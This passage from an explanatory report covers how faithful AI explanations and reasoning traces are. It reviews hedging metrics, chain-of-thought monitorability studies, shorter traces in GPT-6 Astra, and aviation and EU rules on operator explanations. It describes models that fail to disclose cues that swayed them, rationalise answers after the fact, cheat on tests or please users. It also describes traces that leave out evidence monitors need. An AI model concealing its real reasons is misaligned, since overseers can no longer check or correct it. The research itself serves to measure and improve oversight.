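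In those five scenarios, 1 of 200 practical answers was cautious. The practical version of the remaining scenario, about the consulting firm, repeats the 40 per cent figure and includes the question "How should we judge this?" The two Claude models and GPT-5.5 were cautious in all 30 of their answers to it, as they were in the academic version. Gemini was cautious in 4 of its 10.

The study doesn't establish that a request for advice suppresses caution. The missing data could account for much of the drop. The wording could too, since "How should we judge this?" invites more doubt than "Where should we start?" A fairer test would include the same figures in every prompt and vary only the request.

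The request to reconsider is easier to interpret. It shows that the models can usually raise doubts about cause and effect when asked, though the request also tells them what kind of doubt to look for. All the prompts were in Japanese. The only human check covered 50 practical answers by Opus 4.7, which Okumura graded without seeing the judge's grades. The two sets of grades matched in 90 per cent of cases.

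### Counting hedge words

Grading what a hedge adds takes judgement, so it is tempting to count hedge words instead. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, defines a hedging density:

density = sum of (weight × number of occurrences) / number of words

The sum covers a fixed list of words and phrases. Strong expressions of doubt, such as "uncertain", "cannot determine" and "insufficient", have a weight of 3. "Might", "possibly" and "suggests" have a weight of 2, and "may", "often" and "generally" have a weight of 1.

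"High vibration may have contributed to the advice" has eight words and one hedge with a weight of 1, so its density is 1/8, or 0.125. We can compare it with three other sentences:

| Sentence | Weighted hedges | Words | Density | Names a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High vibration may have contributed to the advice. | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | yes |
| Several factors may have contributed to the advice. | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | no |
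| Vibration exceeds the limit; the temperature reading does too, but that sensor is unreliable. | 0 | 14 | 0 | yes |
| The applicant's income is insufficient. | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | yes |

The sentence that mentions high vibration gets the same score as the one that mentions "several factors", although only the first names a cause. The explanation that casts doubt on the sensor gets 0 because "unreliable" isn't on the list. The sentence about income gets by far the highest score, even though it states without hedging why a bank rejected an application. The formula counts the reason for the rejection as an expression of doubt. This matters because credit decisions are one of the study's four subjects.

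Veldanda used the density to look for unequal treatment. Each of 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgements had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by a name. The prompt stated the decision, and five models explained it, which gave 400 pairs of explanations.

The average difference in hedging density within a pair was 0.0096, or about one extra hedging word, such as "may", per hundred words. Veldanda calls this a large effect (0.81, the average difference divided by its standard deviation). The differences were significant for gender, race, age, religion and combinations of these. Prompting two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well to everyone, did not significantly reduce the differences.

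However, the calculation ignores which version had more hedges, so every difference is zero or positive. The average must therefore be above zero unless the two explanations always have exactly the same density. If the signed differences were due only to chance and followed a bell curve centred on zero, this calculation would give an effect size of 1.32, well above the reported 0.81. Showing that the group matters would require comparing these differences with those between two names from the same group, and the study describes no such comparison.

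The study also doesn't report which groups receive more hedging. It does report which groups' explanations made more distinct points, a number that a program estimated by grouping sentences with similar meanings. Explanations for Muslims made 1.55 fewer points on average than those for Christians (p = 0.032), though this comparison used only eight scenarios. Explanations for women made 1.25 more points on average than those for men. Counting points comes closer to measuring omitted causes than counting hedges does, but the models hadn't made the decisions they were explaining, so there were no true causes to compare the points with.

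### Hedging as a sign of a weak answer

In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), counting hedges seemed useful for a different purpose. For questions with two possible answers, such as two possible causes of an event, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models wrote an explanation for each answer, including the wrong one. A separate model then estimated how certain the wording was.

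Explanations of the less plausible answer tended to contain more hedging, and hedging was the best single predictor of which answer was right. Choosing the answer with the less hedged explanation would have been correct 56 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding other features, such as how many steps the explanation needed, raised this to between 70 and 77 per cent.

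The hedging score adds up the scores of all the assumptions in an explanation, so it may partly reflect the number of assumptions. The models are also long out of date, and newer ones may hedge differently. In any case, the result concerns whether an answer is right, and a hedged explanation of a wrong answer can still name every factor that led the model to it.

### How graders treat hedges

Hedging can raise or lower an explanation's score, depending on the rubric. Dalal and colleagues turned their finding into an automatic grader, which gives hedged explanations lower scores because hedging correlated with wrong answers in the examples used to fit it. The judge in the sensor study instead penalizes explanations that don't hedge when the evidence is weak. Okumura's judge gives little credit for a vague hedge but rewards one that names an alternative cause.

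None of these graders scored the same explanation with and without its hedges, so their scores don't show whether graders generally prefer one version to the other. There are some hints that hedges lower scores. Park and colleagues' participants trusted hedged reasoning slightly less than neutral reasoning, and Lamparth and colleagues observe that reward models tend to score confident answers highly.

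If a reward model lowers the score for a hedged cause, training could push a language model to state the cause more firmly than the evidence allows, or to stop mentioning it. Only omitting the cause would make the explanation less complete.

LLM judges can also change their verdicts on how much an answer hedges when they are told that others disagree. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 14 grading tasks, one of which was to rate hedging in answers to political questions. When told that three independent reviewers disagreed with them, the judges reversed 54.0 per cent of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging and substantially changed 31.6 per cent of their verdicts on a five-point scale. Without such pressure, repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts across all the tasks,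 depending on the judge. The study selected items on which judges were likely to be unsure, so the rates for ordinary answers may be lower. A developer who uses a judge once per explanation would rarely face this problem, but it could matter if the model under evaluation can argue with its judge.

### Counting causes with and without hedges

None of these studies isolates the effect of hedging on the number of causes in an explanation. The sensor study changed several instructions together and had no record of the true causes. Okumura's prompts contained different data. Veldanda and Dalal and colleagues measured hedging without checking which causes were present.

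A better comparison would start with decisions whose causes are known. The pump's rule would work, as would the degree-planning program that Lera-Leri and colleagues used, because the program supplies a list of reasons. A language model would receive each decision with its causes and explain it three times: once without hedges, once hedging the decision and once hedging the causes. Only the instruction about hedging would change between prompts. People who didn't know the instructions would count the causes named in each explanation. They would count "vibration may have contributed" as naming a cause, but not "several factors".

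The experiment should run both with and without a word limit, because hedges take up space. The pump's fifteen-word explanation can fit a short hedge: "Vibration and possibly bearing temperature are over limit; either suffices while a standby is available." Replacing "both" with "possibly" keeps the length at fifteen words and preserves all three causes. "It is possible that" would add four words, so something else would have to be cut. If hedged explanations lose causes only under the limit, the loss comes from lack of space rather than from hedging itself.

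Counting the causes an explanation names isn't quite enough, since a hedged explanation could mention vibration, temperature and the standby but no longer say how they combine. To test for this, readers could also use the explanation to predict what the advice would be if the bearing were cool or the standby were broken.

Another useful test would compare hedging while writing with hedging afterwards. In the carts example, the model kept its reasons when it changed only the tone of a finished explanation, but dropped them when it had to explain its doubts. If the model omits causes only when it hedges as it writes, a developer could ask for a plain explanation first and then have the model add the hedges.

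## Whether longer reasoning traces reveal more of the causes

Because a reasoning trace comes before the answer, limiting its length can change the decision itself, which shortening a later explanation can't.

Suppose the model that monitors the pump has to work out its advice in a one-line trace. It might check the vibration and the standby and advise a stop without considering the bearing temperature. Its trace would then be causally complete, because the temperature had no influence on the advice. But the model would advise running a pump with a hot bearing and normal vibration.

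A model's answer does not always depend on its reasoning trace. *FaithCoT-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark of reasoning traces, uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that rationalise an answer the model had already reached. Researchers can look for this by altering the trace, as in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which inserts errors into traces and measures how they affect what the model writes next. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace is no better than an explanation written afterwards.

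### Asking for an explanation can change the choice

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose one gamble from each of several pairs. A gamble might offer a 70 per cent chance of $100 and a 30 per cent chance of nothing. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a mathematical explanation. They then compared the models' choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

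Most models chose more like this agent when they had to add a one-sentence explanation than when they gave none. When they had to give mathematics instead of a sentence, their choices were often less like the agent's. This difference was clearest among conversational models, which lack special training in mathematical reasoning. Ge and colleagues suggest that asking for mathematics may have made these models write more without reasoning better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception because both kinds of explanation made its choices less like the agent's.

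More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made similar choices under all three prompts. They may have worked out their choice in a trace before starting the explanation, though the study didn't test this.

The experiment also did not test whether the order of choosing and explaining matters. The instruction clearly affected many choices, but the explanation itself may not have. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, though in many versions. Even so, a developer who tests a model without explanations and then asks for a one-sentence explanation in the finished product may get different decisions. The same problem could affect any comparison of short and long explanations, including Siegel and colleagues' test of five length instructions, unless the researchers check that the answers stayed the same.

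### One score for the cue and another for everything else

Many tests of reasoning traces work like the word-insertion test, but they add a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. Anthropic's 2025 report *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites, found that the rate at which models disclosed their use of such hints was often below 20 per cent.

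Mentioning the cue accounts for only one factor, however. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, therefore give each model two scores:

- For faithfulness, the model answers a question that contains a cue, and an LLM judge checks whether the trace explicitly acknowledges it.
- For verbosity, several strong models list the factors needed to solve the question, and Claude 4 Sonnet merges their lists. The judge then checks which of these factors appear in the trace that the model writes without the cue.

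The verbosity score counts factors rather than words. Meek and colleagues combine the two scores into a single monitorability score, which measures how well someone can learn about a model's behaviour by reading its trace.

In an invented example, a model must decide whether to stop a pump, and the merged list of factors contains vibration, bearing temperature and the standby pump. The model's trace mentions only vibration, so it scores 0.33 for coverage. The question also includes a remark that the chief engineer wants the pump to keep running, and the model acknowledges this in its trace, which therefore scores 1 for faithfulness. A simple average of the two scores would be 0.67, and an operator couldn't tell from that figure alone that the trace had left out two of the three factors.

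Meek and colleagues found that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. But the faithfulness and verbosity scores come from different traces, so a model with high faithfulness and low verbosity may never have written a trace that mentions the cue and omits other key factors.

The questions came from three collections: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; GPQA-Diamond, which has very hard science questions; and part of BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Monitorability was highest on BBH and lowest on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest of the three. These are the averages for five models:

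| Model | Reasoning model? | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | yes | 68.8% |
| QwQ 32B | yes | 67.3% |
| Qwen 3 | no | 59.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | no | 42.2% |

The reasoning models did better on both scores. The gap was widest when the cue was unethically sourced information, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 43.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 32.8. Reasoning models tend to write longer traces, but their training also differs, so the comparison can't show that length caused the gap.

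The verbosity score favours longer traces because it rewards each listed factor a trace mentions and doesn't penalise irrelevant ones. Similarly, an explanation that copies the whole input gets a perfect score on the Counterfactual Test. The list also contains factors that other models identified as necessary for solving the question, which may not be the ones that influenced this model's answer. A model that guessed could still discuss every factor on the list. Verbosity therefore measures how thoroughly a trace covers the task, and only indirectly measures its causal completeness.

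In 67 to 76 per cent of cases, the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue. Earlier studies had counted these cases as faithful, but Meek and colleagues found that many of the traces didn't mention the cue. A trace needn't mention a cue that had no influence, but an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the model ignored the cue or nearly followed it.

Both scores can also miss causes that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave models pairs of questions with opposite meanings and sometimes got the same answer to both. In one pair about locations, both traces looked plausible, but neither mentioned the order of the places in the question. That order was not a planted cue, and solving the problem did not require considering it.

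### What a monitor can detect

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests whether a monitor, usually another language model, can work out what a model did from its trace. It comprises 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change the input, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect the effect on the answer.
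- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations ask whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The main score, g-mean², is essentially the true-positive rate multiplied by the true-negative rate. If a monitor detects 90 per cent of the answers that a hint influenced and clears 80 per cent of the others, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores 1 × 0, or 0. So a trace that mentions everything doesn't lead to a high score unless the monitor can tell which factors mattered.

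A model might have chosen the hinted option even without the hint, so the calculation adjusts the true-positive rate. Suppose a model picks an option 20 per cent of the time without a hint and 80 per cent with one. The hint accounts for about 60 of every 80 answers that match it, and the monitor shouldn't have to flag the other 20.

OpenAI found that monitorability improved as models reasoned for longer, and that reading the trace was much more informative than reading only the model's actions and answers. Because the researchers varied the reasoning effort of the same models, their results are better evidence about length than a comparison between different models. The exceptions included Scruples, a test of whether a trace reveals that the model is trying to please the user, on which monitorability was very low.

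In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, which reward models for good answers, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. Two runs are too few to show that this holds generally, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

Model size also matters. OpenAI trained a family of models, using amounts of computing power for their initial training that varied by a factor of 100. A small model that reasoned at length could perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor, but needed more computation to produce its answers. A larger model does more calculation for each token, so it may need to write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one departed noticeably from the trend.

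In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint. The questions helped the monitor most when the original reasoning had been brief. The monitor gained less if it saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning trace that preceded it. An operator who asks "Did anything else influence this?" may therefore learn less from the reply than from the reasoning before it.

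A model that writes longer traces isn't always easier to monitor than one that writes shorter traces. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied OpenAI's public evaluations to DiffusionGemma and a corresponding Gemma model. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter traces on every evaluation, yet the two models were similarly monitorable.

### Training models to write less

Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers train models to shorten them. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three ways of doing this:

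- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed limit during training, so it puts no pressure on responses that are already short.
- L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward for missing it in either direction.
- A group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem and favours the shorter correct ones. For correct responses of 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens, the length term is 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5.

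They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. With L1 tested at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, this gave 15 combinations of model and setting. To measure faithfulness, they used Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, in which other models predict answers to similar cases with and without the trace. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but a large cut in length didn't always lower it:

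| Model and method | Cut in trace length | Share of possible improvement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B, group penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, group penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

ThinkPrune also shortened traces by 42 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 29 per cent on Olmo3-7B without lowering the score.

Most of the losses in score came from less consistent answers rather than missing reasons. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for 1 per cent of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91 per cent of its answers for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its traces still presented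 prediabetic glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the score fell from 76.7 to 11.8 per cent. Across all 15 combinations, changes in the score correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

The traces themselves did get worse for pairs of cases with different answers. Even before training, reading the trace made the predictors 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate on these pairs. Training lowered their accuracy by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations. In one pair, two patients differed only in genetic risk, and the untrained Olmo3-7B answered "no" for one and "yes" for the other, so genetic risk was a necessary factor. But the trace for the first patient presented it as unimportant compared with glucose, and all three predictors predicted wrongly.

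Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could still detect planted influences. When the input revealed the user's preferences, the monitor's g-mean² never fell by more than 0.08, even though some traces were 70 per cent shorter. One sentence is enough to disclose such an influence, and even the shortest traces tended to begin by summarising the user's views.

The results were less reassuring for 150 medical questions with a misleading cue, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with L1's 512-token target fell by more than 0.2, including Qwen3-4B, which dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. How much the traces were shortened mattered more than their final length. At this target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

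Some of the shortened medical traces omitted the cue. Others mentioned it only as agreeing with a clinical argument. In Qwen3-4B's traces, the share of the second kind rose from 11 to 37 per cent of the responses that gave the cued answer. A judge that checks only whether the cue is mentioned would pass the second kind, although they don't present the cue as a reason for the answer.

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, earlier studies of length penalties include MacDermott and colleagues (2025), who found no consistent effect on monitorability, and Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who found a reduction in simple tasks. Differences in how heavily the penalties compressed the traces might explain the different results. The new study is broader, but its models have at most 8 billion parameters and it doesn't cover models that carry out long tasks with tools.

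### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

A much larger model shows a similar pattern. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in non-adversarial tests to shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed.

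At the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much shorter traces than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. When OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in two others, including one that tests whether a patient's opinion influences the answer to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of it, much like those in the medical traces that treated a cue as mere agreement.

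Astra's final answers to these health questions, however, cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions earlier evidence that internal traces may be more faithful than visible outputs, but the two can evidently change in opposite directions. A developer who checks only one could miss a change in the other.

Astra may write less partly because it needs less written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a trace, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol can solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its estimate. If a model can reach a decision without writing anything, asking for a longer trace could just produce a longer rationalisation. But the gap largely closed in three environments,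 which suggests that Astra's longer traces still contain useful evidence about its behaviour.

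## What operators of safety-critical systems need

A pilot or an air traffic controller may have only seconds to decide whether to follow a system's advice, while a researcher can spend an hour on a reasoning trace. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which part of an explanation the operator sees first and which part can wait. European aviation regulators have begun to specify what such explanations should achieve, and recent experiments show how a well-written explanation can still fail to help its reader.

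### What aviation guidance asks of an explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. It separates the explanations that engineers need during development and after an operation from "operational explainability", which is for people using the system at work, such as pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. A company that wants approval for a system should meet these objectives for operational explanations:

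| Objective | Subject | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | need | work out what explanation each output needs |
| EXP-11 | clarity | present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | relevance | enable the user to judge whether the decision is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | level of detail | fit the detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust |
| EXP-14 | customisation | let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised |
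| EXP-15 | timing | fit the timing to the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation |
| EXP-16 | further detail | let users ask for an explanation or for more of one |
| EXP-17 | validity | make sure the explanation is valid |

EASA lists six things a relevant explanation might contain: the goal, the assumptions behind the system's training, the reasoning (including causes or the weight of each factor), the context the system considered, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. "Vibration is high" gives the pump's operator only part of the reasoning. But an alert with all six would take too long to read while a bearing overheats, and EASA doesn't rank them.

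EASA expects users to need concise explanations in urgent situations and suggests adding detail when their workload is low. It also expects users to accept less detail when they trust a system and ask for more when they distrust it. Even if users behave this way, their trust is a poor guide to how much detail they need, because operators who trust a system too much are the least likely to notice a missing cause.

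The guidance on timing gives the example of a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The system should tell the crew before it does this, because lowering the gear affects how the aircraft performs. Other explanations can come later. EASA is inconsistent about urgent situations. The paper states in one place that users will need a concise explanation, and in another that they do not need one in real time. Each could be right for a different task. A pilot who has to climb immediately may need only the instruction, but the pump's operator has to know which faults to repair.

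Validity seems to be the objective closest to faithfulness. EASA suggests ways to meet most of the other objectives but none for this one. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which describes a simulation of UK airspace with AI agents, proposes to assess validity when people assess the agents' planning skills. The agents must show their plans in a form familiar to controllers, so an assessor can catch a plan that makes no sense or that the agent later ignores. But a sensible plan doesn't show why the agent preferred it to another, so this check is better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones.

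Two further objectives cover systems operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Users should learn how to respond when a monitor reports this (EXP-18) and receive timely information about unsafe operating conditions (EXP-19). In complex, abnormal situations, a system that collaborates with people should also share its diagnosis, including the root cause, the proposed remedy and the likely consequences (HF-06). For example, a system that gives aircraft instructions by radio should be able to detect that its transmitter has failed.

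### Proposed rules and the AI Act

Issue 02 is guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal was due in 2026. A secondary account, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, says the proposed specifications include operational explainability and that the specifications exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

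EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 for comment in June 2026. The draft adds systems with greater autonomy, whose users may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). According to Issue 02, a fully autonomous system doesn't need to explain itself during operation because it has no user. An accident investigator would still need a record of its decisions.

The proposed specifications respond to the EU's AI Act, in particular its requirements for high-risk systems. Two of these requirements bear on explanations. Article 13, which is mainly about documentation, requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer, the organisation that uses it, can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains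 its output.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on that output too readily, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Neither article explicitly requires a written reason for every output.

*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act also provides a right to an explanation. Article 86 gives this right to people affected by certain decisions, such as rejected job applicants, but it doesn't cover decisions based on high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, so it wouldn't help the pump's operator.

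| Provision | Individual outputs or documentation? |
|---|---|
| EASA, EXP-10 to EXP-17 | individual outputs |
| EASA, EXP-18 | training and instructions |
| EASA, EXP-19 | warnings during operation |
| AI Act, Article 13 | mainly documentation, though users must be able to interpret outputs |
| AI Act, Article 14 | the ability to interpret and override individual outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | individual decisions, explained to the people they affect |

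Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The articles affect aviation indirectly through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the European Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

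In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask whether the role a system gives its user is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. An override button doesn't make that role realistic if the user can't tell when to press it.

### The true cause and nothing false

An operator who acts on an explanation needs it to include the real cause and leave out invented ones. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) measured both with a home-assistance robot in 20 situations where someone might want an explanation. The researchers set up each situation themselves, so they knew the cause. In one, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger.

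They compared three ways of answering a user's question:

- HEXAR has a separate explainer for each of five parts of the robot, such as navigation and planning, and picks the one that best fits the situation and the question.
- The end-to-end method gives all the robot's logs to one language model.
- The all-components method runs all five explainers and has a language model combine their answers.

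With three versions of each task and three wordings of each question, every method produced 180 explanations. Three of the researchers marked whether each contained the true cause and whether it contained anything false, without knowing which method had produced it. The percentages for explanations with the true cause plus something false follow from the reported figures and may be off by a point because of rounding:

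| Method | True cause, nothing false | True cause plus something false | True cause missing | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 93% | 4% | 3% | 1.73 s |
| End-to-end | 66% | 7% | 27% | 7.86 s |
| All components | 67% | 25% | 8% | 10.05 s |

If the researchers had checked only for the true cause, the all-components method would have scored 92 per cent, not far behind HEXAR's 97. But a quarter of its explanations combined the true cause with something false. When the robot was charging, the method correctly said that charging disables navigation, but falsely added that the robot's plan was also wrong. A user who believed this would unplug the robot and then look for a planning fault that didn't exist.

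Checking only for false statements is not enough, because an explanation can avoid them by saying almost nothing. HEXAR once picked the wrong explainer and answered, "I do not have enough information to answer this question," which was unhelpful even though it didn't invent a cause.

The comparison also shows that trying to be complete by including everything that might be relevant can introduce errors. The all-components method had the same specialised explainers as HEXAR, yet 32 per cent of its explanations contained something false, compared with 7 per cent of HEXAR's. Love and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant material from the other explainers, especially the planning explainer, which reported problems that didn't exist.

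The study tested one robot with one small language model, and no users took part. The measure also assumes that each situation has one root cause. If the marking sheet listed only the vibration, "vibration is high" would get full marks. Before anyone applies the measure to the pump, the sheet would have to list every cause, and the markers would have to check for all of them.

### When the explanation is accurate and the data are wrong

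An explanation can describe a system's reasoning correctly and still reassure people when they should be worried. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. A standard method called SHAP calculates how much each input raised or lowered the forecast, and a language model turns those figures into at most six bullet points and 200 words. Explanations of this kind had scored well for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility in an earlier study.

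The readers in all five experiments were the language models that had written the explanations, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and no people took part. The two models made 2,730 judgements about 60 forecasts and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In every comparison below but one, the only difference is whether the reader saw an explanation along with the data. The exception used worked examples, and the explanations accompanied those examples but not the forecast being judged.

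| Task | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Confidence without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Predict how changed inputs affect the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Estimate an error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
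| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
| Recognise a forecast from corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

The explanations did not reliably improve accuracy on any task. That doesn't prove they were useless, since some tasks were very hard for these readers. In the first two rows, the reader had to decide whether the forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. The error was medium for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so always answering "medium" would have been right 48.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the language models were with or without an explanation.

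The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Confidence rose reliably in only one experiment, by 0.14 points (p = 0.002). Some readers in that experiment instead saw an explanation of a different week's forecast. Their confidence rose by 0.09 points, just missing the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and did not differ reliably from that of readers who saw the right explanation (p = 0.12). These results are compatible with Lukassen and colleagues' conclusion that the presence of text matters and its content doesn't, but also with a small effect of content.

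The corrupted data produced a much clearer result. The researchers altered the figures for previous weeks so that consumption looked too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, then ran the forecasting program again and had the language models explain the new forecasts. Readers flagged 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation, but only 15 per cent with one (p = 0.0003). The explanations may also have made readers slightly more willing to accept normal forecasts, so they seem to have made readers more likely to judge a forecast reliable whether or not its data were corrupted. With equal numbers of normal and corrupted forecasts, explanations would lower overall accuracy from 62.5 to 56.7 per cent.

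The explanations were faithful in a narrow sense, because they described how the program had used the corrupted figures, but they did not mention that the figures made no sense for the season. Lukassen and colleagues suggest displaying a separate warning before the explanation when the inputs fall outside the range of the training data. This is close to what EASA asks for in EXP-19. It should also work better than removing the explanation, since readers missed 70 per cent of the corrupted forecasts when they had no explanation.

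Both language models are now old, and the data came from one household. People might do better or worse, particularly engineers who know what consumption should look like in January.

### What controllers can see

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports studies in which air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two agents propose clearances, the instructions controllers give to aircraft. One agent, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, uses optimisation to look for the best solution. Falcon's display circles the aircraft it treats as relevant, draws its plan as lines on the map and lists recent clearances.

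Seeing which aircraft an agent treated as relevant revealed that it was being too cautious. The circles work like a list of factors, which a controller can compare with the aircraft they would have considered. A written justification might have made the same caution sound sensible. The study is qualitative, so it is better evidence of what experts can notice than of how often they do. The agents also aren't language models, and their displays can use the plan directly.

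*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent called Mallard that keeps a history of the strategies it tried and identifies which part of a plan caused a conflict between aircraft. Controllers can replay its decisions step by step, and instructors can check whether its choices match expert judgement. The designers intend this history for training and review because they think, but have not tested, that showing all of it during routine work would burden controllers needlessly.

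### Three explanations of the pump advice

The pump's operator may need an explanation when acting on the advice, when deciding whether to override it, and when investigating afterwards. Suppose, as before, that vibration and bearing temperature are both over their limits and a standby is available, but the temperature sensor has become unreliable. The operator could see an alert first, open a note with more detail, and return to a full record later.

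The alert contains the action and the decisive causes:

> Stop the pump. Vibration and bearing temperature readings are over limit, and a standby is available.

This takes 16 words. It mentions the standby because the advice depends on it, and because the operator may have information that the model lacks. If electricians have taken apart the emergency supply that powers the standby, the word "available" gives the operator a reason to object, which "Vibration is high" alone would not.

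The override note contains what would change the advice and which reading is doubtful:

> Repairing one fault will not change this advice, but repairing both will. Losing the standby will also change it, although the pump would still be faulty. The temperature sensor is unreliable, but the vibration alone is enough reason to stop.

The last sentence keeps the operator from dismissing the advice because of a bad sensor. The warning about the standby keeps the operator from taking "keep running" as a sign that the pump is healthy. The system should establish these facts by rerunning the model with altered readings. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that asking the model to describe its own thresholds is less reliable.

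The record is for the fitter, the engineer or the accident investigator. With invented readings, it might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Readings at 06:10 | vibration 8.2 mm/s (limit 7.1); bearing temperature 96 °C (limit 90); standby available |
| Data quality | a second temperature sensor read 87 °C |
| Model | version, settings and the exact input |
| Output | the advice, the reasoning trace, the alert and the override note |
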